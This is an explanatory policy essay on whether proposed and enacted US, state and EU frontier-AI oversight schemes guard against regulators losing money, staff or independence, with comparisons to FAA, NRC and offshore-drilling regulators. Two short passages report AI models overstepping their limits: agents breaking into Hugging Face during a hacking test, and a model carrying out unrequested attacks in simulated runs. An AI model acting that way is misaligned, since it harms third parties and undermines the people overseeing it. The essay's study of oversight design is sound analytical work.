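Political control can also prevent capture. Mathew McCubbins, Roger Noll and Barry Weingast argued that legislators impose procedures on agencies partly to keep outside groups from capturing officials. Steven Croley thinks the openness of these procedures instead gives regulators more freedom from legislators, because public-interest groups and journalists can follow what an agency does. The well control rule partly supports Croley's view, but Gordon and Hafer's work is a reason to keep elected officials involved.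 The tougher mine penalties under Obama may have come from political direction, and a fully insulated agency might have kept the old ones.

Protecting inspectors' findings makes more sense than protecting every decision an agency makes. An elected government can reasonably relax a rule if it announces the change and gives its reasons, but it should not be able to hide inspection results or remove an official for reporting that the staff cannot do the work. The administration put the Alaska safety regulator on leave after he warned about staffing, and he needed that protection whether or not the offshore merger was a good idea.

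### Eight questions for an oversight design

A new oversight body usually begins with public support and new funding. These questions test whether it would still work ten years later, with less money, a less attentive legislature and an industry that has changed its technology.

1. Who pays for the oversight, and who can cut the money?
2. Who chooses the checker, and can the company punish one who reports a problem?
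3. Who can dismiss the regulator, and for what reasons?
4. Who may widen delegation, and on what evidence?
5. How does the regulator keep up its staff's expertise as the technology changes?
6. Who reviews the regulator, and when?
7. What must the regulator publish, including results that embarrass it?
8. What happens by default if no one acts?

A company's permission to check its own work should ideally expire unless the regulator renews it, while the regulator's duty to inspect should continue until it is openly repealed. Laws often do the reverse, making the company's authority lasting and public review temporary.

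The FAA's ODA programme has some safeguards against weakening but lacks others. Boeing chooses and pays the employees who check its aircraft, but since 2020 the FAA has had to approve them, and the law forbids managers to put undue pressure on them. The president can replace the FAA's administrator. Congress funded extra engineers and inspectors, but only until the end of fiscal 2023, and the FAA does not expect to finish training inspectors on its improved audit systems until 2028.

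The FAA can expand Boeing's authority on its own, except over critical design features whose assumptions the agency has not checked. In 2026 it returned final inspections to Boeing without publishing numerical criteria or the inspection results. The Transportation Department's inspector general can audit that decision, but the expert panel on delegation dissolved after one report.

If the FAA does nothing, Boeing's whole ODA expires in mid-2028. This is a good default because it makes the agency decide again whether to grant it. Until then, Boeing can keep certifying finished aircraft with no scheduled review of that power. The 90-day briefings to Congress have lapsed.

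## Do US federal proposals for AI oversight plan for decay?

Between June and October 2026, two AI companies, the head of a third, two members of Congress and a legal scholar each proposed plans for federal oversight of frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. None had become law by early December. The plans provide fairly well for changes in technology, but much less for the regulator losing its money, staff or political support, which is how several regulators in the earlier cases weakened.

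### Where the proposals stand

The House bill has gone furthest. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) in July. It would create an under secretary of commerce for AI security, who would license private organisations to assess the largest developers. LegiScan listed the bill as pending in committee in September. Trahan outlined a rewrite on 19 November but had not released the full text by 29 November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

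If the bill doesn't pass before this Congress ends in January, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in the next one, when Democrats will control both chambers. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites an exit poll in which more than half of voters said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice. AI seems to have reached the alarm stage of Downs's cycle, when legislators find it easiest to create a strong regulator.

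The other plans are less formal:

- OpenAI published a blueprint, OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), on 2 June. It would make permanent the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department office that tests models by voluntary agreement. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a commentary with the same title, notes that the blueprint came out a day after a White House executive order on advanced AI.
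- Anthropic (2026) set out a framework of duties for developers in June, and later circulated a draft bill to lawmakers. Politico published a leaked copy on 16 October. After critics attacked it, the company's head of federal affairs called its wording on state laws "not precise enough" and promised to revise it, as Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, reports. He suggested that later proposals would deal with some of the other complaints.
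- Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed a Frontier AI Standards Body on 14 July in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. His model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that regulates American brokers with money from the brokers, under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Three days later Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a similar plan, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*.
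- Sunstein (2026), in *The AI Regulatory Commission*, listed sixteen design notes for a new commission, which he called "preliminary, incomplete, and tentative". It would probably have five members, with power to write rules, fine companies and issue emergency orders.

### What the texts provide

The table compares the proposals on the eight questions for an oversight design. "Silent" means a proposal's oversight provisions do not address the point. The Anthropic column describes the June framework except where it mentions the October draft.

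| Question | FRONTIER Act | OpenAI | Anthropic | Hassabis | Sunstein |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays, and who can cut the money? | Fees cover only the register of developers; companies pay their own checkers | Congress funds CAISI; companies hire auditors | Government or pooled money for evaluators; silent on the agency's budget | Mostly industry; silent on who sets the amount | Possibly AI companies |
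| Who chooses the checker, and can the company punish one? | Company chooses; silent on dropping a strict one | Company chooses its auditor; silent on punishment | Company chooses, with random assignment as an option; October draft lets evaluators certify themselves | The new body runs the tests; silent on punishment | Silent |
| Who can dismiss the regulator? | Silent; the commerce secretary appoints the under secretary | Silent | Silent | Silent | President, who might promise to act only for cause |
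| Who may widen delegation, and on what evidence? | Under secretary, after set findings about each applicant | CAISI certifies assessors; silent on evidence | Suggests licensing evaluators; silent on evidence | Testing becomes compulsory once it proves effective; silent on who decides | Silent |
| How does the regulator keep up its expertise? | Expert panels advise on licences; silent on staff | Fast hiring, competitive pay, temporary postings | Wants government able to evaluate models; silent on how | Industry money for talent; tests renewed about quarterly | Silent |
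| Who reviews the regulator, and when? | GAO reports yearly, but on the private checkers | Silent | Courts, for overreach | Federal oversight; silent on timing | Courts |
| What must the regulator publish? | Register, threshold decisions, final emergency orders | Silent; developers publish findings | Silent; developers and evaluators publish | Silent | One early report on risks, perhaps with a public version |
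| What happens if no one acts? | Licensed checks may never start; emergency orders lapse | Company may release its model | Missing evaluations are violations, but the agency must pursue them | Testing stays voluntary | Silent |

Only Sunstein discusses who could dismiss the regulator. He thinks Congress probably can't create an independent commission after the Supreme Court's 2026 ruling on removal protection, and suggests that the president could publicly promise to respect such protection anyway. He admits that nobody could enforce the promise. The next president might also see no reason to keep it.

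Sunstein opens with the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the Environmental Protection Agency and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau as examples. The FRONTIER Act names no regulatory model, but its licensed organisations would do for the Commerce Department roughly what Boeing's ODA unit does for the FAA. The bill's arrangement is safer in some ways than Boeing's. The checkers work for an organisation separate from the developer, and that organisation must send each report to the government and the developer at the same time. If it finds that an AI model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the commerce secretary within 72 hours.

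The bill also gives these organisations a reason to report weak safeguards. The under secretary must revoke an organisation's licence if models it verified turn out to lack adequate safeguards, unless it had reported the weakness and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer failed to carry out.

### A threshold that can only rise

The FRONTIER Act covers developers whose models took more than 10^26 computing operations to train. The under secretary must review that threshold at least every two years and may raise it but not lower it. The same one-way rule applies to the revenue and spending thresholds that decide which companies have the heaviest duties.

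Computing power is a convenient measure because it roughly indicates what a model can do. But engineers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing. Suppose a model able to help someone build a biological weapon takes 2 × 10^26 operations to train today, and the amount needed halves every year. In two years, training such a model would take 5 × 10^25 operations. A company could then train an equally dangerous model that the Act did not cover.

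The bill directs the under secretary to set the thresholds to capture the models and developers that pose catastrophic risk, and to account for gains in efficiency. If the under secretary concluded that a threshold should be lower, they could not lower it unless Congress amended the law.

The one-way rule is defensible because it stops an agency from gradually extending its reach to start-ups and universities, and the leading developers will probably keep training larger models and so stay covered. But dangerous models could fall below the threshold if they become cheaper to train, much as offshore drilling outgrew MMS when it moved into deeper water. Anthropic's framework accounts for this by starting from a threshold ten times lower, having an agency review coverage every year, and suggesting an additional test based on what models can do. Hassabis would define frontier models by their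 scores on tests that his new body regularly updates.

### What happens when the regulator is late

OpenAI wants CAISI to evaluate the most capable models before release, once the office has enough staff and expertise. CAISI could recommend changes but not block a release. If it missed its legal deadline for any reason, including a shortage of staff or equipment, the company could release the model without penalty.

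Without such a rule, an underfunded office could delay every new model, as the overstretched Atomic Energy Commission delayed reactors in the 1960s. OpenAI's rule would let companies avoid this delay by releasing models the office hasn't checked.

Suppose CAISI has enough staff to evaluate the 20 models that companies submit each year. If Congress then halves the staff and submissions rise to 30, CAISI can evaluate only ten, and the other 20 reach the public without an evaluation, although nobody has broken a rule. Companies would have little reason to complain to Congress about the shortage, because the default lets them release models that CAISI hasn't evaluated. By contrast, utilities that wanted new reactors in the 2000s needed the NRC to process their applications, so they had a reason to want it well funded, and Congress raised its budget by about half.

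A different default could protect companies from delay and still require models to be checked before release. For instance, a company whose evaluation was overdue could release its model after publishing an assessment by a CAISI-certified outside evaluator. OpenAI already wants CAISI to certify such evaluators for periodic reviews.

The FRONTIER Act has a less obvious gap of the same kind. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years must hire a licensed organisation to judge whether their safeguards are adequate. This duty begins no earlier than a year after the under secretary licenses the first organisation able to take the work. The under secretary has 180 days to write the licensing rules but no deadline for issuing a licence, so the duty will never begin if no organisation is licensed.

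The under secretary could end up licensing no auditors even while acting in good faith. Before issuing a licence, the under secretary must find that every element of the applicant's plan is adequate, which may be hard to conclude in such a young field. A separate yearly audit would still start, since it doesn't require a licensed auditor, but it would check only whether a company followed its own safety framework, not whether the framework was good enough. GAO's yearly report would at least show that nobody held a licence.

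Funding may also be short. The June draft of the bill would have given CAISI $300 million over three years, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft*. The July version omits this funding. It lets the under secretary collect fees from developers, but only enough to run the register they must join. The rest of the office would depend on annual budgets, as MMS did.

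Emergency suspensions would also expire by default. The commerce secretary could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk for up to 45 days, then renew the suspension for 90 days at a time, with a new finding for each renewal. No other federal official, including the president, could restrict a model on that ground. These limits protect companies from a vindictive administration, but they could also allow a dangerous model to return to use if a busy or unwilling secretary let an order lapse.

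### Who pays the evaluators

Under the House bill, developers choose and pay the organisations that assess them. The Council on Foreign Relations compares this kind of arrangement with credit ratings. A company that wants to sell bonds pays an agency to rate them, and can switch to a rival if it expects a better grade. Before the 2008 financial crisis, the agencies gave their highest grades to many mortgage securities that later failed.

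The bill contains some protection against this. A developer and its yearly auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the developer may not make payment depend on the audit's result. The ban on payment by results does not cover the licensed organisations that judge whether safeguards are adequate, but the under secretary must write conflict-of-interest rules for them and could include it. The bill does not stop a developer from replacing a strict organisation with a more lenient one, or require it to explain the change. American public companies must disclose when they change accountants, and a similar rule would be easy to add to the bill.

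The bill also protects licensed organisations from lawsuits over catastrophes involving models they assessed. The only exception is for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct, which the victim must prove by clear and convincing evidence. Without this protection, few firms would probably take the work, because one missed warning could bankrupt them. But it leaves the loss of a licence as the main penalty for careless work, and that penalty depends on the regulator staying alert.

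Anthropic's June framework calls this problem "evaluator shopping" and offers remedies as options rather than requirements. Government agencies could rate evaluators, for instance on how rigorous their public reasoning is, and randomly assign highly rated ones to developers, particularly when the stakes are high. A common industry fund could pay evaluators, so that no single developer could threaten their income.

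Random assignment has a discouraging precedent. In 2010 the Senate voted to have a government-supervised board assign rating agencies to certain new securities. The final law ordered a study instead, and the SEC never adopted the scheme. Although the agencies had just contributed to a financial crisis, the remedy lost support, much as Downs would expect once legislators started weighing its drawbacks.

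Anthropic's October draft dropped the stronger remedies. Hashim reports that it has no licensing and lets evaluators certify themselves. Hashim also quotes a public post by Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, warning that evaluators would compete to offer the "least bothersome audits" at the lowest price. Licensing would set a minimum standard, though it would not end that competition.

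Hassabis's plan would prevent AI developers from shopping for a lenient evaluator because there would be only one tester. Similarly, a broker cannot stop paying FINRA and hire a more lenient regulator. The industry as a whole can still influence a regulator it funds, so FINRA requires public members to outnumber industry members on its board.

The Council on Foreign Relations warns that a public-majority rule can fail through "composition drift", in which conflicts of interest among the public members move the board away from public priorities. For example, if a board has six public members and five from industry, and two of the public members start consulting for AI companies, the public members still hold an official majority, but seven of the eleven members have ties to the industry. Hassabis wants independent technical experts and open-source representatives on his proposed board, but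 he doesn't propose a public majority or a rule on conflicts of interest. A conflict-of-interest rule would be hard to write for AI because much of the expertise is inside the companies.

The board might also have to make decisions that its funders dislike. According to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), the board could coordinate an industry-wide slowdown if dangers mounted. A slowdown would cost the companies that fund the board far more than an ordinary safety rule would.

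FINRA's record does not show whether industry funding makes a regulator lenient. In 2009 a committee of its board found that its examiners had missed chances to investigate Allen Stanford, whose fraud took about $7 billion from investors. But a year later the SEC's inspector general reported that some SEC staff had suspected Stanford since 1997, and the SEC does not depend on brokers for its budget in the same way. INPO, the nuclear industry's inspection body, is also funded by its industry, and it did well with the backing of a strong government regulator. Hassabis wants federal oversight for his proposed body but does not name an agency to oversee it as the SEC oversees FINRA.

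The Council on Foreign Relations would let companies pay for shared testing equipment, but would use only money from outside the industry to fund the standards that define "safe" and "tested". This seems sensible, since a company gains more from a weak standard than from biased equipment. But politicians can cut public funding, as a senator threatened to do to the NRC in 1998, so funding for the standards would need to be secure as well as independent of the industry.

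### Evaluators inside the laboratories

An embedded evaluator works inside a developer all year instead of testing a model shortly before release. Part of the case for this comes from the Council on Foreign Relations, which argues that a certificate issued on one date is unreliable for a system that keeps changing. It also notes that developers now decide whether to give outside testers access, one release at a time and under non-disclosure agreements.

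The House bill would require something close to embedding, though nobody would have to work at the developer's offices. A licensed organisation would assess the developer continuously, including its internal use of unreleased models. The organisation could see unredacted records and question staff. It would report at least every six months, and within seven days of deciding that an earlier finding of adequate safeguards no longer held.

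According to Bullock's comments on Zvi Mowshowitz's blog, Anthropic's leaked draft specifies that auditors work on an ongoing basis and has better provisions on their access to information. Bullock expects more ambitious bills for embedded auditors in the coming months.

Such evaluators might resemble the NRC's resident inspectors or Boeing's unit members, depending on who employs them. Both groups see work as it happens, so an evaluator in the building can see a worrying test result before managers decide how to describe it. But a resident inspector is a civil servant, while a unit member works for the company being checked. An evaluator from a firm hired by the developer would fall between the two, because the developer could not dismiss that person directly but could decline to renew the firm's contract.

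The missed corrosion at Davis-Besse suggests that an inspector's familiarity with a site is a danger whoever the employer is. The NRC limits how long an inspector can stay at one plant, but the House bill sets no such limit for AI evaluators. The bill calls the person who signs each report the "lead assessment partner", a term that resembles the one accountants use. American law requires the lead partner on a public company's audit to rotate off after five years, and the bill could have included a similar rule.

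Anthropic suggests cooling-off periods before evaluators can take jobs with developers, which would reduce the temptation to go easy on a future employer. OpenAI instead suggests temporary government postings for experienced AI researchers. This would bring expertise into CAISI quickly, but some of its staff would expect to return to the companies they were evaluating. Because so few people are qualified, strict limits on these moves might leave the regulator short of experts. If the limits are loose, its staff might come to see problems as the industry does.

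An evaluator or employee who finds a problem also needs a safe way to report it. ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* says the bill gives whistleblowers no way to report violations. This claim is slightly too strong, because any member of the public could confidentially report a serious safety incident. But the under secretary would not have to review these reports, and the bill does not protect the people who make them from retaliation. OpenAI and Anthropic both recommend protecting developers' employees from retaliation.

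### Private regulators or a public agency

The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, have proposed that governments set the results they want and license private regulators to achieve them. Companies would have to buy oversight from one of these regulators. Much of the FRONTIER Act's design comes from this proposal. Fathom, an organisation that supports independent verification, praises the bill for setting one public standard while letting licensed organisations compete to improve their methods. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation also likes that Congress would not write detailed technical standards into law.

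This could slow one kind of decay. A rule about testing AI models would probably be out of date before it took effect if rule-making moved at the pace Shapiro described. A private organisation can change its tests in weeks and pay salaries that a government can't. But someone in government still has to recognise when those tests are poor. The bill requires applicants to explain how their methods will keep pace with the technology, but contains nothing about hiring Commerce Department staff who could judge those explanations. If the department had too few experts of its own, it would have to trust the organisations it licensed, as MMS trusted oil companies.

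Some people doubt that a powerful agency is a good idea. Critics of the NRC say it kept reactors from being built, and an AI regulator could likewise delay useful products. Bullock thinks it might make sense to limit rule-making and emergency powers if one does not trust the executive branch, because a president who disliked a company could abuse them. That worry is reasonable given the White House's control over the NRC since 2025.

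Anthropic's draft guards against abuse by tightly limiting the Commerce Department's powers. To block a model, the department would have to persuade a federal court, which would decide every question without deferring to the department or to independent evaluators. The court would have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, objects that the draft does not also tell the court to consider the harm from leaving the model in use. Hashim adds that the department could never set standards for evaluators or define what counts as a safe model. An administration could hardly abuse such limited powers, but a later, more careful administration would need a new law to strengthen them.

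The June framework was more balanced but had a similar gap. It listed several safeguards against an agency that does too much, including court enforcement, narrow grounds for action and fast judicial review, but none against an agency that does too little. The NRC's advisory committee long had the right to propose a rule and get an answer within 90 days, and an AI law could give outside experts the same right.

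### Preemption and the missing backstop

The July bill would preempt some state laws, meaning that federal law would override them. It would bar states from imposing new obligations on AI developers for public disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting connected with catastrophic risk. The *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026), from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, names laws in California, New York and Illinois as the targets. The ban has no end date and would apply as soon as the bill became law, even if the under secretary never licensed anyone to check the largest developers.

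The June draft would have blocked more kinds of state law, but only for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Even so, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter against it, Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports. One of them, Utah Republican Doug Fiefia, told a panel in December that "three years is a lifetime in AI", according to Keith's *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026). But an expiry date would have made Congress look again at whether the federal regulator was working. The July bill narrowed the ban and removed the expiry date.

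A second regulator matters most when the first one weakens. Suppose that any regulator has a one-in-five chance of becoming lax within ten years. If a federal and a state regulator weakened independently, the chance that both would become lax would be one in 25. But they aren't independent, because the same companies lobby both and federal officials can put pressure on states. In February 2026 the White House wrote to the Utah Senate to oppose a bill by Fiefia that would have made AI developers publish safety plans, and the Senate did not pass it. The chance that both become lax is therefore higher than one in 25, though probably still lower than the one-in-five chance for a single regulator.

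One level of government can also push another to do better, as the federal government did in North Carolina by threatening a takeover after the Hamlet fire. Under the July bill, no state could make a similar threat to the Commerce Department.

The bill does give states a limited role in enforcement, which could help if the Justice Department lost interest. State attorneys general could sign up to receive safety reports and sue developers for breaking the federal rules, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. But they could enforce only the duties in the federal law, and a federal lawsuit over the same violations would put theirs on hold. They would also have to sign up through a procedure that the under secretary is allowed, but not required, to write, so an inactive regulator might leave them with no clear way to take part.

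Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade group, argued on the same panel as Fiefia for one consistent national approach. He warned that conflicting state rules could be especially costly for smaller businesses. That concern is valid for AI law in general but weaker here, because the bill covers only developers that train enormous models. His group also estimates that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. That estimate depends on the group's own assumptions about how fast companies will adopt AI.

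OpenAI wants federal law to override state laws on frontier safety once a comprehensive federal framework is in place. In June Anthropic set a stricter condition for overriding state laws, requiring federal law to match or exceed the strongest measures in Anthropic's own framework. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* adds that this preemption should be "surgical". The October draft was broader. Hashim reports that it would override mostly the same state laws as the House bill and would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk.

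Both companies' stated conditions concern how strong the federal system is when Congress creates it. Neither company's conditions would restore state powers if that system later lost half its staff. To plan for decay, Congress could make preemption last only while the regulator met certain standards, such as having licensed evaluators at work and publishing its reports on time. Congress could also have preemption expire after a fixed period unless it voted to renew it.

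Trahan's November outline instead proposes "floor preemption", under which the federal law would set a minimum and states could keep or pass more protective laws. This would restore most of the missing backstop. But Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) raises the question of who would decide whether a state law is "more protective". If courts decide, companies could delay a state law for years by suing. If the Commerce Department decides, a regulator that had grown lax could strike down the state laws meant to make up for its laxity.

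## Do AI laws and bodies already in place plan for decay?

The federal proposals are still pending in Congress, but three American states and the European Union already have laws on advanced AI. The US and British governments also run institutes that test AI models, and AI companies have made safety promises, but neither the institutes nor the promises have a basis in statute.

Five laws matter most here:

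- **California's SB 813**, signed on 9 September 2026. The state's Government Operations Agency must work out by January 2028 how to designate "independent verification organizations", which are auditors with proven expertise in AI risk. The text, printed in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), does not require any developer to hire one.
- **California's AB 1405**, signed the same day. From January 2029, anyone who audits whether an AI system's controls comply with California law must register with the state, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026).
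- **Illinois's SB 315**, signed in July 2026. It is the first American law to require outside audits of large AI developers, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The audits are yearly and start in January 2028. They apply to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue and a model that took more than 10^26 computing operations to train.
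- **New York's RAISE Act**, which takes effect in January 2027. Large developers must publish their safety protocols and report incidents within 72 hours (Government Technology), but they do not need an outside audit.
- **The EU's AI Act**, adopted in 2024. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must test them and report serious incidents. As Mehta (2026) notes in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, a code of practice finished in July 2025 spells out these duties.

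### Auditors and the companies that pay them

The California and Illinois laws let a developer pay its own auditor. SB 813 and the Illinois law forbid payment that depends on the result, and Illinois also bars the developer and auditor from holding a financial interest in each other. These rules would stop crude bribery, but an auditor could still go easy on a client to keep the contract.

SB 813 offers some warning of this problem, because each designated organisation must report every year on funding changes that affect its independence. If one developer's share of an organisation's income grew from a tenth to half in the five years after designation, the organisation would have to report it, but someone at the agency would still have to notice and act. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), a record of the bill's versions, shows that an early draft made each designation expire after three years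 unless the state renewed it. The final law lets the state end a designation but sets no expiry date, so an organisation keeps its status by default.

AB 1405 has stricter rules about jobs. An auditor may not negotiate for work with the company during the audit, but could start the day after it ends, because lawmakers dropped a 12-month ban on taking a job there afterwards. The law still bars people who recently worked for a company from auditing work they were responsible for there.

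An auditor can also depend on a company for access to its models. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. The non-profit METR, which evaluates AI models, investigated the break-in. According to *California is deciding who may verify AI*, a news article republished by the senator who wrote SB 813, the investigation used about $400,000 worth of model access that OpenAI provided free. The model METR used came from the same family as one that took part in the attack. A ban on payment by results does not address this dependence, because a company displeased with one investigation could refuse access for the next.

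The law firm Latham & Watkins expects few auditors to qualify in Illinois at first. Financial auditors may not know enough about AI, while AI safety researchers may lack audit experience or independence from the developers. This shortage would make it harder for a developer to switch to a more lenient auditor. But the state may hesitate to act against a careless auditor if nobody can replace it.

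### What the state and the public can see

Under AB 1405, the auditor gives its report to the company, and nobody is required to publish it or send it to the state. California can investigate if somebody complains, and the law protects audit firm employees who do so. But a company and its auditor might both be happy with a lenient audit, and the state would probably never learn of it unless an employee spoke up.

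Illinois requires much more openness. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. From January 2029, the state must also publish a yearly report on safety incidents and developments in frontier models, according to Carahsoft's *Illinois Policy SB 315* (2026). The yearly report would give journalists and legislators a regular occasion to look at AI safety, as the leak statistics do for British offshore drilling.

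However, the developer only has to send Illinois officials the redacted copy of the audit, and it can restrict the auditor's note-taking and copying to protect secrets. These limits would make it hard for the state to tell whether an auditor had been thorough, though there are good reasons to guard information that could help someone steal a model or build a weapon.

The Illinois audit is also limited because it tests whether the developer complied with the law, and one of the law's main duties is to follow a safety framework that the developer writes itself. A developer can relax its framework as long as it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days. The next auditor could then truthfully report full compliance with a weaker framework.

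### Money, expertise and review dates

SB 813 gives the agency new work but no money to do it. An earlier draft would have let the state charge fees to the organisations it designated, but the final version does not mention fees. AB 1405 charges auditors a yearly fee, but the agency can spend the money only if the legislature approves. California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025) reports the agency's estimate that an earlier version of the law would cost $5 million to $10 million a year. If 50 audit firms registered, each would have to pay $100,000 to $200,000 a year to cover that. Small firms might leave the market, or the state might spend less on oversight.

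The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* charges large developers for the cost of administering it and gives the work to the state's emergency management and homeland security agency. New York created an office in its Department of Financial Services, which oversees banks and insurers. AI companies will be only one of several groups with an interest in these agencies, which should make capture harder, as it probably did for Britain's Health and Safety Executive. The agencies are more likely to lack expertise, since their main work has little to do with training AI models.

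New York amended its AI transparency law before it took effect. The amendments, signed in March 2026, added reporting and registration duties, according to MLex's *New York expands requirements of state's AI transparency law* (2026). AI Law Wiki (2026) reports that they also reduced the penalties and brought the law closer to California's existing rules for frontier developers. Lower penalties weaken the law on paper, but this looks more like the end of the original bargaining than decay. Developers must renew their registration every two years, which keeps the state's records current but doesn't test whether its oversight works.

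The EU AI Act has the clearest plan for checking on the regulator. Article 112 requires the European Commission to evaluate by August 2028 whether its AI Office, which oversees general-purpose models, has enough powers and resources. The Commission must also review the whole Act by August 2029 and every four years after that. Under Article 70, member states must report every two years on whether their AI regulators have enough money and staff.

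The Commission can also change the amount of computing that brings a model under the Act's strictest rules, set at 10^25 operations. It can lower this threshold if dangerous models come to need less computing to train, whereas the FRONTIER Act in Congress would only allow its threshold to be raised.

But the AI Office is part of the Commission, so the Commission will be reviewing itself. A finding that the office needs more staff would also not provide the money to hire them. Mehta also points out that AI systems used only inside a company fall largely outside the Act. According to the National Law Review, amendments that took effect in July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028. Some of those duties will have applied for only a year by the general review in 2029.

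### Institutes and promises without a statute

CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing office, began in November 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it in June 2025. According to Mehta, the change moved it toward standards and innovation, and focused its testing on demonstrable cyber, biological and chemical risks. These are among the most serious dangers of AI, so the change looks more like refocusing than weakening.

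In 2025, President Trump revoked an order by President Biden that had required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety test results. CAISI cannot demand incident reports or punish a company, so it depends on voluntary agreements. Oversight weakened because of the revocation rather than CAISI's new name. The revocation and the renaming both happened without a vote in Congress, as did the split and merger of the offshore regulator.

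Britain founded its AI Safety Institute in the same month as the American one and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Ministers said it would focus on threats such as cyberattacks, crime and weapons, and would not work on bias or free speech. People who consider bias a safety problem can reasonably call this a loss.

But the institute still publishes findings that are awkward for the companies it works with. In September 2026 it reported on an early version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with some safeguards switched off. In 29.2 percent of simulated runs, the model carried out an attack that nobody had asked for, according to The Next Web. So "refocusing" seems the fairest description here too. The institute is vulnerable mainly because no statute secures its budget or its access to new models.

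The White House accord of September 2026 is too new to have decayed. Trump signed it with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company, and that Trump would name someone to oversee it. It is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. The accord may strengthen oversight, since it commits several leading developers to outside auditors, which no federal law does, but it might also make a binding law seem less urgent. Oil companies made voluntary promises after the Exxon Valdez spill and had largely forgotten them within twenty years.

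Anthropic had promised in its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of safety rules it wrote for itself, to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. It dropped that promise in a new version that took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. A reasonable argument for this change is that a careful company that stops alone may only let a less careful one get ahead. The new version also added safety roadmaps and risk reports, which could help outsiders learn more about what the company is doing.

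Still, the promise no longer applies when competitors are close behind, which is when it mattered most. The change weakens the commitment, even if it was the right decision for the company. It also shows how the Illinois audits could lose their value, because an auditor who checks a company against its own policy can only use the policy in force.

### Do the precedents carry over?

Most of the earlier declines took years or decades, and most followed a disaster. AI models change within months, and no AI accident has yet been comparable to Piper Alpha or Deepwater Horizon. A few companies also have most of the AI expertise.

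Similar objections appear in research that compares AI with nuclear technology. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons from the nuclear case. Critics of the comparison say that AI is harder to monitor than nuclear material because it is software, that it develops faster, and that private companies lead the work. They also say that governments don't share a view of the danger, as they did after the bombing of Hiroshima.

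Hatz replies that a comparison can be useful even when the two technologies differ a lot. If a policy worked for reactors but would fail for AI, finding out why is useful. However, she accepts that nobody can rerun history with one thing changed. Some of the works she reviewed treat the NRC and the FAA as possible blueprints for an AI regulator, and she describes research on domestic regulation as quite optimistic. The history of both agencies is a reason for more caution, because an AI regulator modelled on them could also come to depend on information from companies.

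The speed of AI is the strongest reason to expect faster decay. Mehta estimates that AI capability doubles in anywhere from weeks to a few quarters. If it doubles every six months and a regulator takes four years to write a rule, the low end of Shapiro's estimate for American agencies, capability will have doubled eight times by then, to 256 times its starting level. MMS fell behind over about two decades as drilling moved into deep water. An AI regulator could fall just as far behind before it finished its first important rule, even with a steady budget and honest staff.

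Mehta proposes a partial remedy, borrowed from banking rules that require a bank to hold more capital when it takes more risk. A government coordinator would score each AI system that a company uses internally by multiplying its training compute by ratings for autonomy and reach, each between 0 and 1. For example, a system with 100 units of compute, an autonomy rating of 0.5 and a reach rating of 0.2 would score 10. If the company connected the system to more of its computers, raising the reach rating to 0.6, the score would triple to 30. The company would then have to add safeguards, such as extra independent testing, even if no one passed a new rule.

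This would protect against a regulator that stops paying attention, but not against one that wants to be lenient, because someone still has to set the ratings. Mehta would also leave the coordinator final discretion over how requirements rise and fall with the pace of AI progress across the industry. As a warning, Mehta cites American financial regulators, who in 2023 tightened the rules for deciding which financial companies could endanger the whole system and in 2026 proposed to reverse part of the change.

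Public attention may fade more slowly for AI than it did for oil spills, because AI fits Downs's conditions for a fading issue less well. Many people use AI or worry about what it will do to their jobs, and new models and incidents keep it in the news. But an oversight system created without a prior disaster may be weak from the start. SB 813, for example, is voluntary, so it could not become much less strict.

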